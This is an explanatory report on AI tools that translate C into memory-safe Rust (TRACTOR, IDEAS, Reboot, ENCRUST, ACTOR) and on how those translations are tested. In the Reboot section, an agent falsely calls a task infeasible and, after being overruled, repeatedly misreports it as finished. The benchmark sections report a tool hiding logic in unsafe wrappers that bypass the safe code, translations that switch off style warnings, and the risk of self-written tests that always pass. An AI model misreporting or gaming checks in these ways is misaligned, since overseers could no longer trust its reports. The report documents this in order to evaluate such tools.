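# AI code translation and vulnerability discovery as preventive cyber defense

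## Software vulnerabilities, memory-safe languages and AI used as a bounded service

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not allow. Many of the most damaging vulnerabilities are in programs written in C, a language from the 1970s still used in phones, spacecraft and operating systems. C gives programmers direct control over memory and makes them responsible for managing it correctly. AI systems can now translate C programs into Rust, a newer language designed to prevent most memory errors. They can also search existing code for flaws and write fixes. Preventive cyber defense means doing this work before an attack, so that attackers find fewer flaws to exploit.

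### The life of a vulnerability

In 2016 Matt Miller of Microsoft accidentally introduced a memory error into the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in the code that reads executable files. Miller (2020) later told a security conference that a researcher known as j00ru had found it. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-1345, and the year in that number suggests it was in Windows for about three years.

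Other flaws follow much the same course. A programmer makes an error, reviewers miss it, and the product ships. Somebody notices the flaw months or years later. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who check that it is real and not already known, and judge how serious it is. They write a patch (a corrected piece of code), test it, release it and publish a notice, usually with a CVE number. Every owner of an affected machine then has to install the patch, which some do within hours and others never do.

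A flaw is a zero-day until a patch is released, even if it is already public because a finder tired of waiting for a slow maintainer and published first. After the release it is an n-day for as long as some machines remain unpatched. The owner of a machine can deal with an n-day by installing the patch, but a defender is protected against a zero-day only if they found the flaw first or their software never had it.

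A flaw does no harm until someone writes an exploit, a program or input that makes use of it. Most flaws have no known exploit. In the Microsoft records from 2006 to 2019 that Miller presented, the flaws that attackers did exploit were most likely to be used first as zero-days, before a patch was available, in attacks on chosen targets. Installing patches promptly could not have protected those victims.

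### An eight-byte password

Dan Wallach works at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he manages TRACTOR, a program to automate translation from C to Rust. In his 2026 keynote at the NDSS security symposium, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, he used a very short C program to show what a memory error looks like. The C program sets aside eight bytes of memory for whatever the user types and, beside them, a number called `success`, which starts at zero. It copies the input into the eight bytes and compares it with the correct password, "s3cr8tpw". If the two match, it sets `success` to 1. At the end, it prints a welcome if `success` is not zero.

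The vulnerability comes from C's standard function for copying text, `strcpy`, which copies until the input ends without checking whether it fits in the destination. Suppose the flag is stored directly after the eight bytes and the user types nine letters. The ninth letter then overwrites `success`. The password comparison fails, but nothing resets the flag, and since a letter is not zero, the user still gets the welcome. Writing past the end of the reserved memory like this is called a buffer overflow. Even the correct password causes one, because C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the eight characters of "s3cr8tpw" take up nine bytes. The extra zero has no visible effect, since the flag it overwrites is already zero.

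Writing past the end of an array is undefined behavior, which DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) explains as behavior for which the language standard gives no specification. Which bytes the write changes depends on how the compiler has arranged memory, which attackers study closely. In a larger program, the neighboring bytes may determine which instruction runs next, and an attacker who controls them can run their own code.

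Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in five countries, compares it to asking for item 11 from a list of ten, which may return an item from some other list. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an error of this kind. The code accepted a length from the attacker without checking it, and so leaked sensitive data from nearby memory.

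A small change to the password program would produce the other common error, use-after-free. Suppose the program took its eight bytes from a shared pool of memory, returned them after the check, and later read the same address again. By then, another part of the program might be using those bytes, perhaps to store text from a stranger. The program would read that text as if it were the old password entry.

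### What Rust guarantees

Rust handles these two errors in different ways. It prevents use-after-free through ownership and borrowing rules, which the compiler checks before the program runs. Every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the memory, and the programmer cannot free it too early or twice. Assigning a value to another variable moves the ownership, and the compiler rejects any later line that uses the old name. Code that needs to read or change a value without owning it can borrow it through a reference. Many parts of a program may hold references for reading, or a single part may hold one for writing, but not both at once. No reference may outlast the owner. The altered password program would not compile, because its second look at the returned bytes would break this last rule.

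Safe Rust prevents overflows by checking each array access against the length that the array carries. Ownership does little to prevent them. The compiler catches some violations. Others appear only when the program runs, and it then stops instead of writing into adjacent memory. When Wallach asked Google's Gemini model to translate the password program into safe, simple Rust, the result had no eight-byte buffer and no flag. It stored the input as a string of whatever length the user had typed and compared that with the password.

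A compiler cannot verify some operations, such as accessing hardware directly or calling an old C library. Rust allows these operations in code marked with the keyword `unsafe`. In such a block, a programmer may follow raw pointers (bare memory addresses, as in C), call functions that are themselves unsafe, alter global variables and insert machine instructions. The code may be correct, but the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for its memory safety. Microsoft (2019) noted that the marking greatly reduces the amount of code that security reviewers must search for memory errors. This benefit depends on keeping the marked parts small. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, point out that translating C into entirely unsafe Rust brings no additional safety.

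A program written entirely in safe Rust can still have vulnerabilities. Wallach says safe Rust would eliminate overflows, use-after-free and type confusion (treating data of one kind as another), and would help with several other errors. It would not stop Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the processor's timing. It also does not prevent a program from misreading its input and then making a bad decision. Stopping a program in a controlled way can cause harm too. Wallach traces a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to Rust code that required a value where there was none. Gemini's version of the password program has no memory errors, but it still contains the password in plain text for anyone who can read the file.

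### Where the 70% figure comes from

The case for switching to memory-safe languages rests largely on the finding that roughly 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes from several counts, most by companies that examined their own products. CISA's 2023 guide collects these counts, and *Memory safety*, from the Chromium project behind Google's Chrome browser, details Chromium's count.

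| Where the flaws were | What the count covered | Share due to memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | Flaws with a CVE number, 2006–2018 | about 70% |
| Chromium | 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015 | around 70% |
| Mozilla | 34 bugs of high or critical severity | 32 of 34 |
| Various products (Google's Project Zero team) | Zero-days of 2021 | 67% |

In Chromium, use-after-free accounts for half of the memory errors.

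These are large programs with a lot of C and C++ (a descendant of C with the same weakness), so the figure should not be applied to all software. A website written in Python, for example, would have quite different faults. The Australian Cyber Security Centre quotes a more careful estimate from Consumer Reports, which attributes to memory errors 60 to 70% of vulnerabilities in browsers and kernels and of security bugs in C and C++ code. Memory errors may also be overrepresented among known vulnerabilities, because they tend to crash programs and automatic tools detect crashes easily.

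That objection applies less to Project Zero's number, because the team studied flaws that attackers had actually used. The gap between memory errors' share of all flaws and their share of exploited ones may even have grown. CPO Magazine, reporting on 2025 guidance from the US National Security Agency and CISA, says memory errors fell from about 70% of Microsoft's flaws in 2016 to 50% more recently. But it says they made up 75% of the flaws that attackers used in another Project Zero count.

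These companies had been trying to lower the figure for years. Microsoft (2019) reported its 70% "despite mitigations including intense code review, training, static analysis, and more" (static analysis automatically inspects code without running it). Wallach lists twelve such remedies under the heading "We've tried everything!", which overstates things a little, since CISA still recommends the older measures for code that nobody can move to a safer language soon. But his list is good evidence that urging C programmers to be careful has reached its limits.

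### Prevention and active response

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) describes the aim of prevention as eliminating an entire class of vulnerabilities before they happen. Rewriting a program in Rust does this for memory errors. Finding and patching flaws one at a time is also prevention, but it leaves the cause of new ones in place.

Many defenses limit the damage from flaws instead of removing them. The best known is the sandbox, a closed compartment in which a program handles untrusted material, so that an attacker who takes over the compartment still has to break out of it. Chromium has relied heavily on sandboxes, but its developers say they are near the limit of what sandboxes can provide, because each one is a separate process and processes use up a device's resources. They conclude that the most economical way to stay ahead is to "squash bugs at source".

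Active response begins when an attack is under way. Defenders look for the intruder, disconnect machines, lock accounts and repair the damage. In the most aggressive form, they attack the intruder's own computers. They work on live systems, with partial information, against someone who reacts to what they do, and a mistake can shut down a hospital's network just as the attack would have. Prevention mostly involves working on a copy of the source code, so developers can discard a bad translation or patch before it reaches users.

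Responding to an intrusion tempts people to let machines decide more than preventive work does. During an intrusion, as in missile defense and financial trading, seconds can matter, and whoever waits for human approval may lose. Preventive work has deadlines too, sometimes tight ones once attackers know of a flaw, but there is normally time for a person or a test to check a result before anyone relies on it.

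### AI as a set of services

The argument about speed comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that also offers a way to think about AI for preventive work. Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of advanced AI without building a single general agent that pursues goals in the world and keeps improving itself, which is what much of the writing at that time pictured. People want AI to do things like prove a theorem, design a spacecraft or drive a car, and he called these services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. A typical service is optimized to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his view, a sufficiently wide range of services, including the service of developing new ones, would amount to general intelligence without a general agent at the centre.

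Drexler's main example is translation between human languages, where the task ends once the translated text is produced. A translator may need wide knowledge of history or chemistry to do this well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate and needs no plan for the world outside the task. Drexler saw practical advantages in this arrangement because developers can test each part separately, compare independent attempts at the same task, and have one system look for faults in another's work.

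Code seems to suit this scheme even better than prose. In translation, the system takes a C program and returns a Rust program. In bug-finding, it takes a body of code and returns a report, ideally with an input that makes the program crash. Neither task requires a system that stays on after delivery. The client can also check the product by machine far more thoroughly than a translated novel, by compiling the Rust program or rerunning the input to see whether the crash recurs. These checks are incomplete, since a program can compile and still behave differently from the original, but they are easy to repeat.

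Drexler's scheme has weak points, some of which he named himself. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expected different services to run on substantially distinct systems, but Gemini, which translated Wallach's password program, is a general model that can also write poems. With such models, the boundary has to come from the assignment, the permissions and the checking, and whether it holds in practice is an empirical question. Another weak point is that an attacker could use the same vulnerability report that a maintainer needs to patch a flaw. Drexler listed both computer hacking and computer security as examples of services, and he warned that AI services could give more power to people who mean harm.

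Defenders can use AI systems as bounded services to translate code, find flaws and write patches, but attackers can use similar AI to exploit the flaws that remain. Whether defenders can make software safer faster than attackers can exploit it depends on how well translation, flaw-finding and patching each work, and on how long a finished fix takes to reach the machines that need it.

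## How AI tools translate C into Rust

Programmers could convert C to Rust automatically before language models could write code well. The standard tool, C2Rust, from the companies Immunant and Galois, is a transpiler, a program that translates code into another language by fixed rules. According to its documentation, the main goal is to preserve what the program does, so that existing tests still pass, and getting safe and idiomatic Rust "ultimately requires manual effort". AI tools try to automate that work. Some start from C2Rust's output, and others from the original C.

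### Rule-based translation

Wallach's keynote shows how C2Rust translates a C program with one working line, which prints "Hello" and the word the user typed after the program's name. A Rust programmer would need two statements, one to take the word, or an empty text if there is none, and one to print the greeting. C2Rust produces about 35 lines. They switch off a list of compiler warnings, declare C's own printing function, convert the user's words to C-style strings and add the null pointer that C expects at the end. Then, in unsafe code, they find the right word by counting forward from a raw memory address. Wallach calls the translation "bug-for-bug compatible" because, like the original, it crashes if the user types no word.

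C2Rust's output is also hard to read. Galois' *Using GPT-4 to Assist in C to Rust Translation* lists comments, `for` loops, macros and readable control flow among the things C2Rust does not preserve well, and says fixing them takes many hours of manual work.

With real programs, the length of C2Rust's output becomes a problem in itself. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) ran C2Rust on six interpreters, programs that execute code written in another language. One of them, a Python interpreter, grew from 23,271 lines of C to 97,354 lines of Rust, with 7,701 raw pointer declarations. The translation still passed all 83 of its tests, and C2Rust is generally good at preserving behavior.

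C2Rust passed 204 of 338 test cases in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026). Of the 134 failures, 128 came from a single digital signature program, SPHINCS+, which the benchmark counts once for each of its 128 build configurations. Two SPHINCS+ files declare a function named `randombytes`, one with a return value and one without. C2Rust copied both declarations literally, and the resulting program compiled but ran incorrectly.

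Researchers have tried to clean up C2Rust's output with further rules. The tool Crown analyzes which pointers own the memory they point to and gives some of them safe types. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the raw pointer declarations in the Python interpreter from 7,701 to 5,608, which still leaves many to fix by hand.

### Why pointers are hard to translate

A C pointer is a memory address with a type, and the type gives a translator little information about how the pointer is used. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, a post on the programming-language blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, gives the example of a function that swaps two integers through the pointers `int *a` and `int *b`. In C, a caller may pass the same address twice, and the swap then changes nothing. Rust's borrowing rules forbid this for references, so a translator can use references only if no caller passes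 the same address twice. C2Rust has no information about whether callers do this, so it keeps the raw pointers.

In C, `int *` can stand for the start of an array, a value that may be missing, or a block of memory that the function has to free. Rust has a different type for each of these. The right choice depends on how the rest of the program uses the pointer, and the code that shows this may be in another file.

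Even with the right types, the translated code may not look like what a Rust programmer would write. To add up the numbers in a linked list, a C programmer follows a pointer from each item to the next until the pointer is null. The usual Rust version is a single line that sums the list's items, with no visible pointers or loop.

According to the blog, the whole task is ill-defined, because C guarantees more than most programs need. For example, a C loop counter has its own memory address, which the loop can pass to another function. Rust's usual loop has no equivalent. The translator has to decide whether the program relies on that address, and has to make many similar decisions. Preserving everything C allows produces unsafe Rust, so translating into safe Rust requires judging what the programmer meant.

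### DARPA's TRACTOR program

Language models can often make that judgment from names, comments and the surrounding code. When DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024, Wallach said that anybody could paste C code into a chatbot and ask for safe, idiomatic Rust, and that the answer was "often very good, but not always". DARPA says the program's goal is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. It wants researchers to combine language models with static analysis and with dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs.

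Proposals were due in November 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. Wallach says their approaches range from machine learning to programming-language research. Intel has one team, and Galois has another with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. Aarno Labs (2025), a Boston company, uses program analysis and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a $5 million award to Wisconsin, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois for translation tools that also rely on formal verification. DARPA funding also supported Schesch and Ernst's work.

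MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' tools on its own collection of C programs. The first round used small programs written for the evaluation, and afterward Wallach thought it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

### How Intel's IDEAS works

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) is an unusually full account of Intel's tool, IDEAS (Improved Decoding and Equivalence Testing at Scale). The language model only translates. Ordinary software selects the next piece of C, the model's input and where its output goes. The model cannot run anything or choose its own strategy.

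IDEAS first uses static analysis of the source code and the files that control how the program is built to list the program's symbols (functions, data structures and global variables) and map which symbols use which others. It then translates the symbols in dependency order, so whatever a function needs is translated before the function itself. When symbols refer to each other in a circle, IDEAS translates them together.

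For each symbol, IDEAS assembles a context for the model. This contains the C code, the existing Rust for the things that code uses, and examples of C code that will use the symbol later. Because space is limited, IDEAS includes the full Rust text only for functions one call away. For the rest, it includes only the signature, which is the function's name and the types it takes and returns. This loses little, because a Rust signature already contains the information a caller needs for memory safety. Arvinte and Cornelius saw no drop in quality.

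Choosing the examples of later use takes more care, since hundreds of functions may use the same data structure. IDEAS ranks the examples by the difficult constructs they contain, and one with a void pointer (a pointer to data of an unspecified type) ranks above one without, however many easier constructs the other has. Pointers to functions rank next, followed by unions, which store different types of data in the same place, and then ordinary pointers, arrays and fields.

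IDEAS then calls the model with a prompt of about 3,500 tokens that describes common ways to express C patterns in Rust. It starts every translated module with a line that makes the compiler reject all unsafe code. If the model's output does not compile, IDEAS calls the model again, up to a set number of attempts. If every attempt fails, IDEAS stops and returns what it has translated so far.

A half-translated program cannot run as it is, because the remaining C functions cannot call safe Rust functions directly. IDEAS adds a wrapper around each translated symbol, which accepts C's pointers, converts them and calls the safe version. A conventional tool generates the wrapper's signature, the model fills in the body, and IDEAS rejects the result if any byte of the signature has changed. The wrappers may contain unsafe code, but they are in a separate package and are not shown to the model when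 it writes the safe core. According to the tool's guide, *IDEAS*, a third package holds the remaining C, which shrinks as translation proceeds.

With the wrapper in place, IDEAS removes the old C function, builds the mixed C and Rust program, and runs any available tests. If a test fails, it translates the function again from scratch; otherwise, it moves on to the next one. Once no C is left, the developers can remove the wrappers and keep a program entirely in safe Rust, unless other C programs still need the old interface.

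### The type behind a void pointer

Data structures need particular attention because IDEAS translates them early and many functions depend on them. If it translates a structure incorrectly, it may not detect the error until hundreds of symbols later.

Arvinte and Cornelius present a C structure, the header of an array, with four fields: a length, a capacity, a temporary number and `void *hash_table`. The last field's name suggests that it points to a hash table, a data structure for fast lookup, but its C type only records that it contains an address. A translator that saw the header alone would have to guess what the field points to, or keep a raw pointer.

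The missing type appears in a function that searches the table. The function converts the field's pointer to `stbds_hash_index`, a structure defined elsewhere in the program, before using it. IDEAS ranks void pointers highest, so it selects this function as an example of later use and shows it to the model. With that context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the right type in all ten attempts. It wrote the field as `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>`, which means the header either owns one such table or has none.

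IDEAS also tests a data structure before any function uses it. The model writes two conversion functions, from C to Rust and back, and a test that sends sample data through both and checks that nothing has changed. This is an easy way to catch lost fields. But the model writes the converters and the test in the same call, and Arvinte and Cornelius warn that it could produce converters that do nothing and tests that always pass.

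### Translating a Git library

In a large trial, Intel used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate the example command-line program of libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git. The C code has about 112,000 lines and 4,600 symbols, including 133 that depend on each other in a circle. The translation cost an average of 55 cents per symbol, or roughly $2,500 in all, and produced about 116,000 lines of Rust without any unsafe code. No symbol failed more than four times in a row before it compiled.

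Intel left out the library's tests to find out how hard it would be for a person to repair a translation that had been checked only by the compiler. The program could display its help text, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. Because the translation was in safe Rust, the program at least stopped in a controlled way.

The repair took eight hours of human work over four sessions and about $6.50 for an AI assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A one-line change fixed a comparison that checked whether two pieces of data had the same address instead of the same content. Other faults were omissions. Part of Git's object storage was missing, and the model had left several file operations as stubs, which are functions with the right signature but no real content. Stubs compile, so the compiler could not have found them.

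Afterwards, the program ran the official benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. That is impressive for a day's work, but these checks covered only one subcommand and one script, so other stubs may remain.

### Results on smaller projects, with tests

Intel also ran IDEAS on 80 C projects from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's second set. These projects have 150 to 3,000 lines each and focus on awkward uses of memory. This time, experts had written tests that compare the Rust with the C. Arvinte and Cornelius report results with and without feedback from these tests during translation.

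| Model | Test feedback | Tests passed | Projects that passed all their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 87.8% | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 99.0% | 73 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

The choice of model made more difference than the feedback, since Claude without feedback did better than GPT-5.4 with it. The percentages of tests passed slightly overstate the results, because some projects have many tests and others only one. Under a stricter count by project, even the best combination of model and feedback left five small projects with at least one known error.

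Many C programs have no tests that would work on a Rust translation, so Intel had an AI agent write some. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Intel gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, one C library at a time in an isolated environment and told it to test every branch (each way the code can go at a decision point) using only the library's public functions. Across 68 libraries, its tests covered 88% of branches on average, with a median of 91%. The median cost per library was $4.20, and the average was $13.20.

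Two libraries had much lower coverage, but manual inspection showed that their public functions could not reach the remaining branches. When IDEAS used the AI-written tests for feedback instead of the experts' tests, its translations were no worse. The largest project in this experiment had 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that larger code will need a reliable way to divide it.

### Starting from a program that already works

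Galois's tool, CRISP (C to Rust for Idiomatic and Safe Programming), starts from C2Rust's output and uses symbolic tools, which reason about code by exact rules, to guide a language model and limit what it can change. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025), a talk from Immunant, justifies such hybrids on the grounds that program analysis and rewriting rules scale poorly, while language models can suggest complicated changes that rules cannot, provided that something checks their suggestions. Galois's *CRISP & CLEAR* adds that using AI alone leads to compiler errors, inputs too long for the model and invented code.

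Galois' guide to its CRISP software, *TRACTOR CRISP*, describes how the tool translates C into Rust. CRISP first produces unsafe Rust, using a transpiler named Hayroll or, if that fails, C2Rust. A language model then rewrites parts of the code as safe Rust, and CRISP accepts a change only if the program still builds and passes its tests. If a change fails, the model can try to repair it. CRISP repeats this process until it detects no unsafe code that it could still make safe. Galois is building a second tool, CLEAR, to prove, rather than only test, that the C and Rust versions behave alike.

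This approach provides a complete program to run at every stage, whereas IDEAS needs wrappers to run a mixture of C and Rust. But the translation can inherit C2Rust's mistakes. Schesch and Ernst tried two other tools that improve C2Rust's output, and both failed all 128 configurations of SPHINCS+, as C2Rust had.

*ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also begins with C2Rust, and it requires the whole program to compile and pass its tests after every step. It works on one function at a time, starting with those that call no others. A language model splits each function into a safe inner function and a wrapper, which keeps the old name and raw pointers so that the rest of the program can call it as before. After five failed attempts, ENCRUST restores the unsafe original and moves to the next function. At the end, it removes as many wrappers as it can and changes their callers to call the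 safe functions directly.

Data shared between translated and untranslated code makes translation difficult. If a translated function and an untranslated one both had a pointer to the same text, and the translated function became the text's owner, Rust would free the text when that function finished. The untranslated function could then cause a use-after-free, the kind of error that the translation was meant to remove. ENCRUST's instructions to the model therefore require safe code to copy such data and never to own the original. Tests will usually expose a violation, but only in code that they run.

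Global variables are harder still, because changing the type of one affects every function that uses it. ENCRUST leaves them to a second stage, where an agent can read and edit the entire program. The agent chooses the simplest safe replacement that fits. A value that never changes becomes a constant, a changing number gets a type that several parts of the program can update safely, and anything more complex gets a lock. The agent replaced 227 of 363 global variables.

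On 15 programs with almost 200,000 lines of C, ENCRUST kept every test passing but reduced the number of unsafe lines by only 38%. The tests ran only 314 of the 1,210 functions in the seven programs from GNU Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools. Sim and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one would probably do better.

### Rebuilding a program feature by feature

Interpreters are worth translating because they often run untrusted code. They are awkward to translate function by function because the code for a feature such as regular expressions (patterns for searching text) may be spread over many files. Reboot, a system that Wang and colleagues developed at the National University of Singapore and Amazon, divides a program by features instead.

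In Reboot, AI agents first strip down the C program, removing one or a few features at a time and testing each smaller version. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter of about 17,000 lines, the complete program is level 16. Level 14 lacks regular expressions, level 1 can do arithmetic, and level 0 can only print a piece of text. Reboot translates level 0 into Rust and then restores the features in reverse order, with a working Rust interpreter to test after each step.

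The agents may restructure the code freely between steps, and Rust often requires them to. When mujs finds an error in a regular expression, the C code jumps out of several nested functions, and the program must then explicitly free the memory they allocated. The Rust version passes an error value back through each function, and Rust frees the memory automatically. This changes the signature of each of those functions, which would be difficult for a tool that had to preserve every function's interface.

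Agents with this much freedom need supervision. In Reboot, one agent translates, a second runs tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, and a third reviews the code. A manager agent assigns the tasks, and a conventional program ensures that no agent skips a check. When these measures fail, Reboot calls in a person. During the translation of picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, an agent said that removing the unsafe code was infeasible. A person overruled it and suggested another approach. The agent then repeatedly reported that it had finished when unsafe blocks remained.

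Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate all six interpreters into Rust with no unsafe code, and the translations passed every test Reboot had been given. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost between $460 and $1,780, and needed a person's help 1 to 11 times, for about five minutes each. Wang and colleagues also wrote tests that the agents never saw. Pass rates on these ranged from 62% for the Python interpreter to 92% for the interpreter of a language named Wren. The translated mujs passed 84% of the official JavaScript tests that the C original passes.

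The full title of the blog post about the sins of C says that no language model can rewrite them away. Reboot's results suggest that this is too pessimistic about memory safety, at least for programs of this size. But they support the post's other claim, that nobody has a good way to show that a translation is correct, because Reboot's translations passed all the available tests and still had dozens of failures on new ones.

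### Libraries with fixed interfaces

An interpreter that runs as a separate program can change internally in any way as long as its output stays the same. A library is more constrained because other programs call its functions by name and expect particular types. Okhravi and colleagues require translated libraries to keep the names and signatures of the C originals, so that a developer can swap in the Rust version without changing anything else. An organization can then replace a large system piece by piece. However, the translated library must contain some unsafe code because C programs will still pass it raw pointers.

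Tools that aim for cleaner code can violate this requirement. Schesch and Ernst describe how C2SaferRust, one of the tools that improve C2Rust's output, replaced a raw pointer in a function's signature with a safe Rust type. This made the library safer but unusable by the programs that depended on it.

Schesch and Ernst's own system, ACTOR, gives an agent the whole project and a prompt. The prompt for libraries is 166 words long and tells the agent to preserve the signatures and to use safe Rust internally where possible. A second agent tests the result against the C code. ACTOR passed 325 of the 338 test cases, and C2Rust passed 204. Without SPHINCS+, C2Rust did slightly better, passing 204 of 210 against ACTOR's 197. ACTOR's advantage on these other programs is the quality of its code, which is about half as long as C2Rust's. In an earlier version of the article, *Agentic translation of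 C to Rust*, two experienced Rust programmers rated samples for style on a scale from 1 to 5. ACTOR's translations averaged 3.0 and C2Rust's 1.0, so ACTOR is still some way from TRACTOR's goal of matching a skilled developer's code.

Half of the Rust that ACTOR wrote for the TRACTOR cases is unsafe. The same approach produced only 2% unsafe code on CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects whose translations do not need a C-compatible interface. The interface requirement seems to cause much of the difference, although the two collections also contain different programs.

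A good translation confines this unsafe code to thin wrappers around safe functions, as IDEAS, CRISP and ENCRUST try to do. Lincoln Laboratory's software can count the unsafe operations in a translation, but it cannot distinguish wrappers that only convert types from wrappers that contain program logic. In at least one case, Okhravi and colleagues found that a team's tool had written a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that duplicated the entire program logic and never called the safe function.

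## How translations are tested against the original program

Most C programs have no written specification, so anyone who checks a translation has to treat the original code as correct, bugs included. A Rust translation is equivalent if it behaves as the C program does on the inputs that matter. This is hard to establish because C doesn't fully define how some code behaves, and nobody can test every input.

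### When the C code has no definite meaning

If a user types nine letters into the password program described earlier, the program writes past the end of its buffer. The C standard allows any result, but the compiled program may well print its welcome message. A Rust version that rejects the input removes a vulnerability but also changes the program's behavior.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory compares translations with the compiled C program. Okhravi and colleagues state its rule as "C means what LLVM does". LLVM is the compiler software behind both Rust and the C compiler the laboratory uses. If the compiled C always gives the same output for an input, the Rust translation should give that output too, even if it results from undefined behavior. Taken literally, the rule would require a Rust password program to let in the user with the nine letters. In practice, the laboratory marks tests known to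 trigger undefined behavior, excludes them from the automatic score and assesses them separately.

Okhravi and colleagues are unsure what a translator should do with undefined behavior, but they consider silently changing it the most dangerous option. Preserving the flaw keeps the translation consistent with the original program, while adding error handling or letting safe Rust stop the program sacrifices that consistency for safety. Safe Rust still misses some errors because it runs some arithmetic checks only in debug builds. A number that grows too large for its type may stop the program on the developer's machine but silently wrap around on a user's.

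Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, instead counts a difference between the two programs only on inputs for which the C is well defined. To check this, Hassnain builds the C with two compilers and turns on their sanitizers, which insert checks for memory errors and other undefined behavior. The C must also give the same result at three optimization levels. The sanitizers still missed one program that read leftover data from memory, so Hassnain had to exclude it by hand.

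When the C has an ordinary bug, a translation that gives the right answer fails the comparison. This happened with one small text-buffer library, and Hassnain counted the difference as a defect in the translation because the C is the standard of comparison. A maintainer might welcome the fix but would still need to know about it, because other programs may rely on the old behavior.

A written specification could in principle replace the code as the standard. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had language models describe 300 short C programs in English and then write Rust from the descriptions alone. With GPT-5.2, the Rust passed as few as 86% of the programs' tests, compared with 98.6% when the model translated the code directly. The pass rate rose to 95.3% when the model first turned each description back into C and revised the description if that C failed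 the tests. Even for short programs, the descriptions lost details that the tests could detect. Giving the model both the code and the checked description brought the pass rate to 98.3%. The Rust written from descriptions alone was more idiomatic than the direct translations and had about a sixth as many unsafe blocks.

### Lincoln Laboratory's benchmark

The TRACTOR benchmark consists of C programs and libraries with test vectors, which record inputs and expected results. A program's vector lists the command-line arguments, typed input and environment settings, followed by the C version's output, error messages and return code. If the program works with files, the vector can also include a script that prepares them and a record of every file the C version created, changed or deleted. The Rust translation must match all of these results, although a vector can allow small variations, for example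 in decimal numbers.

Testing a library requires a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The laboratory's harnesses load a compiled library, call one of its functions, and compare the results with those recorded from the original C version. Each harness works for both versions because a translated library has to keep the same interface.

The laboratory gave the teams some of the test cases six months before the evaluation and withheld the rest. During the evaluation, the tools receive the C source and build instructions but no test vectors, so they cannot adjust their code to the expected answers.

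The test cases come in increasingly difficult sets called batteries. Programs in the first do not allocate memory while running or use parallel execution. The second adds memory allocation, multiple pointers to the same data, functions stored as data, and file access. It also includes a few Underhanded C Contest entries, which are written so that their real behavior is hard to see in the source. Three larger projects accompany the batteries: a library that generates Perlin noise, the SPHINCS+ signature program, and a modified libgit2 with about 100,000 lines of code.

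Okhravi and colleagues score translations on four measures, roughly in this order of importance:

- Correctness is agreement with the test vectors. They make no claim to have proved equivalence.
- Safety covers the number of operations that require unsafe Rust and the way the translator handles undefined behavior.
- Speed covers the translated program's running time and memory use, and also how many lines of C the tool translates per hour.
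- Idiomatic quality combines automatic warnings with human ratings.

The automatic part of the last measure is easy to manipulate. It relies on the Rust compiler and on Clippy, a tool that flags poor style, and a single line of code can switch off Clippy's warnings for a whole project. Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations that do this. Human reviewers therefore also rate the code in six areas, such as error handling and the use of ownership. They use five grades, ranging from code they would reject outright to code that could serve as a teaching example.

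### How the TRACTOR teams did

Lincoln Laboratory publishes the teams' results separately from the benchmark. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the laboratory's evaluation of six teams on the first battery of 150 C programs. The teams' pass rates averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%, a large gap for programs the laboratory had chosen to suit Rust.

ORBIT is another translation system developed outside TRACTOR. Farrukh and colleagues tested it on 13 of the 15 programs that the six teams had failed most often. Two to four teams had succeeded on each, and ORBIT succeeded on nine of the 13. These results are not directly comparable because the published results do not show how each team did on these 13 programs, and because Farrukh and colleagues wrote some initial tests by hand to guide ORBIT.

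The failures often came from standard functions that look alike in C and Rust but behave differently. One C library computes a contrast ratio with `pow`, which raises a number to a power. C converts the inputs to 64-bit precision, but ORBIT chose a Rust function that works in 32 bits, so the results differed slightly for some inputs. Another program repeats whatever the user types. The C function that prints the text stops at the first zero byte, which marks the end of text in C, while the Rust function prints everything. These translations passed 62.5% and 75% of their test vectors, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed the mistakes.

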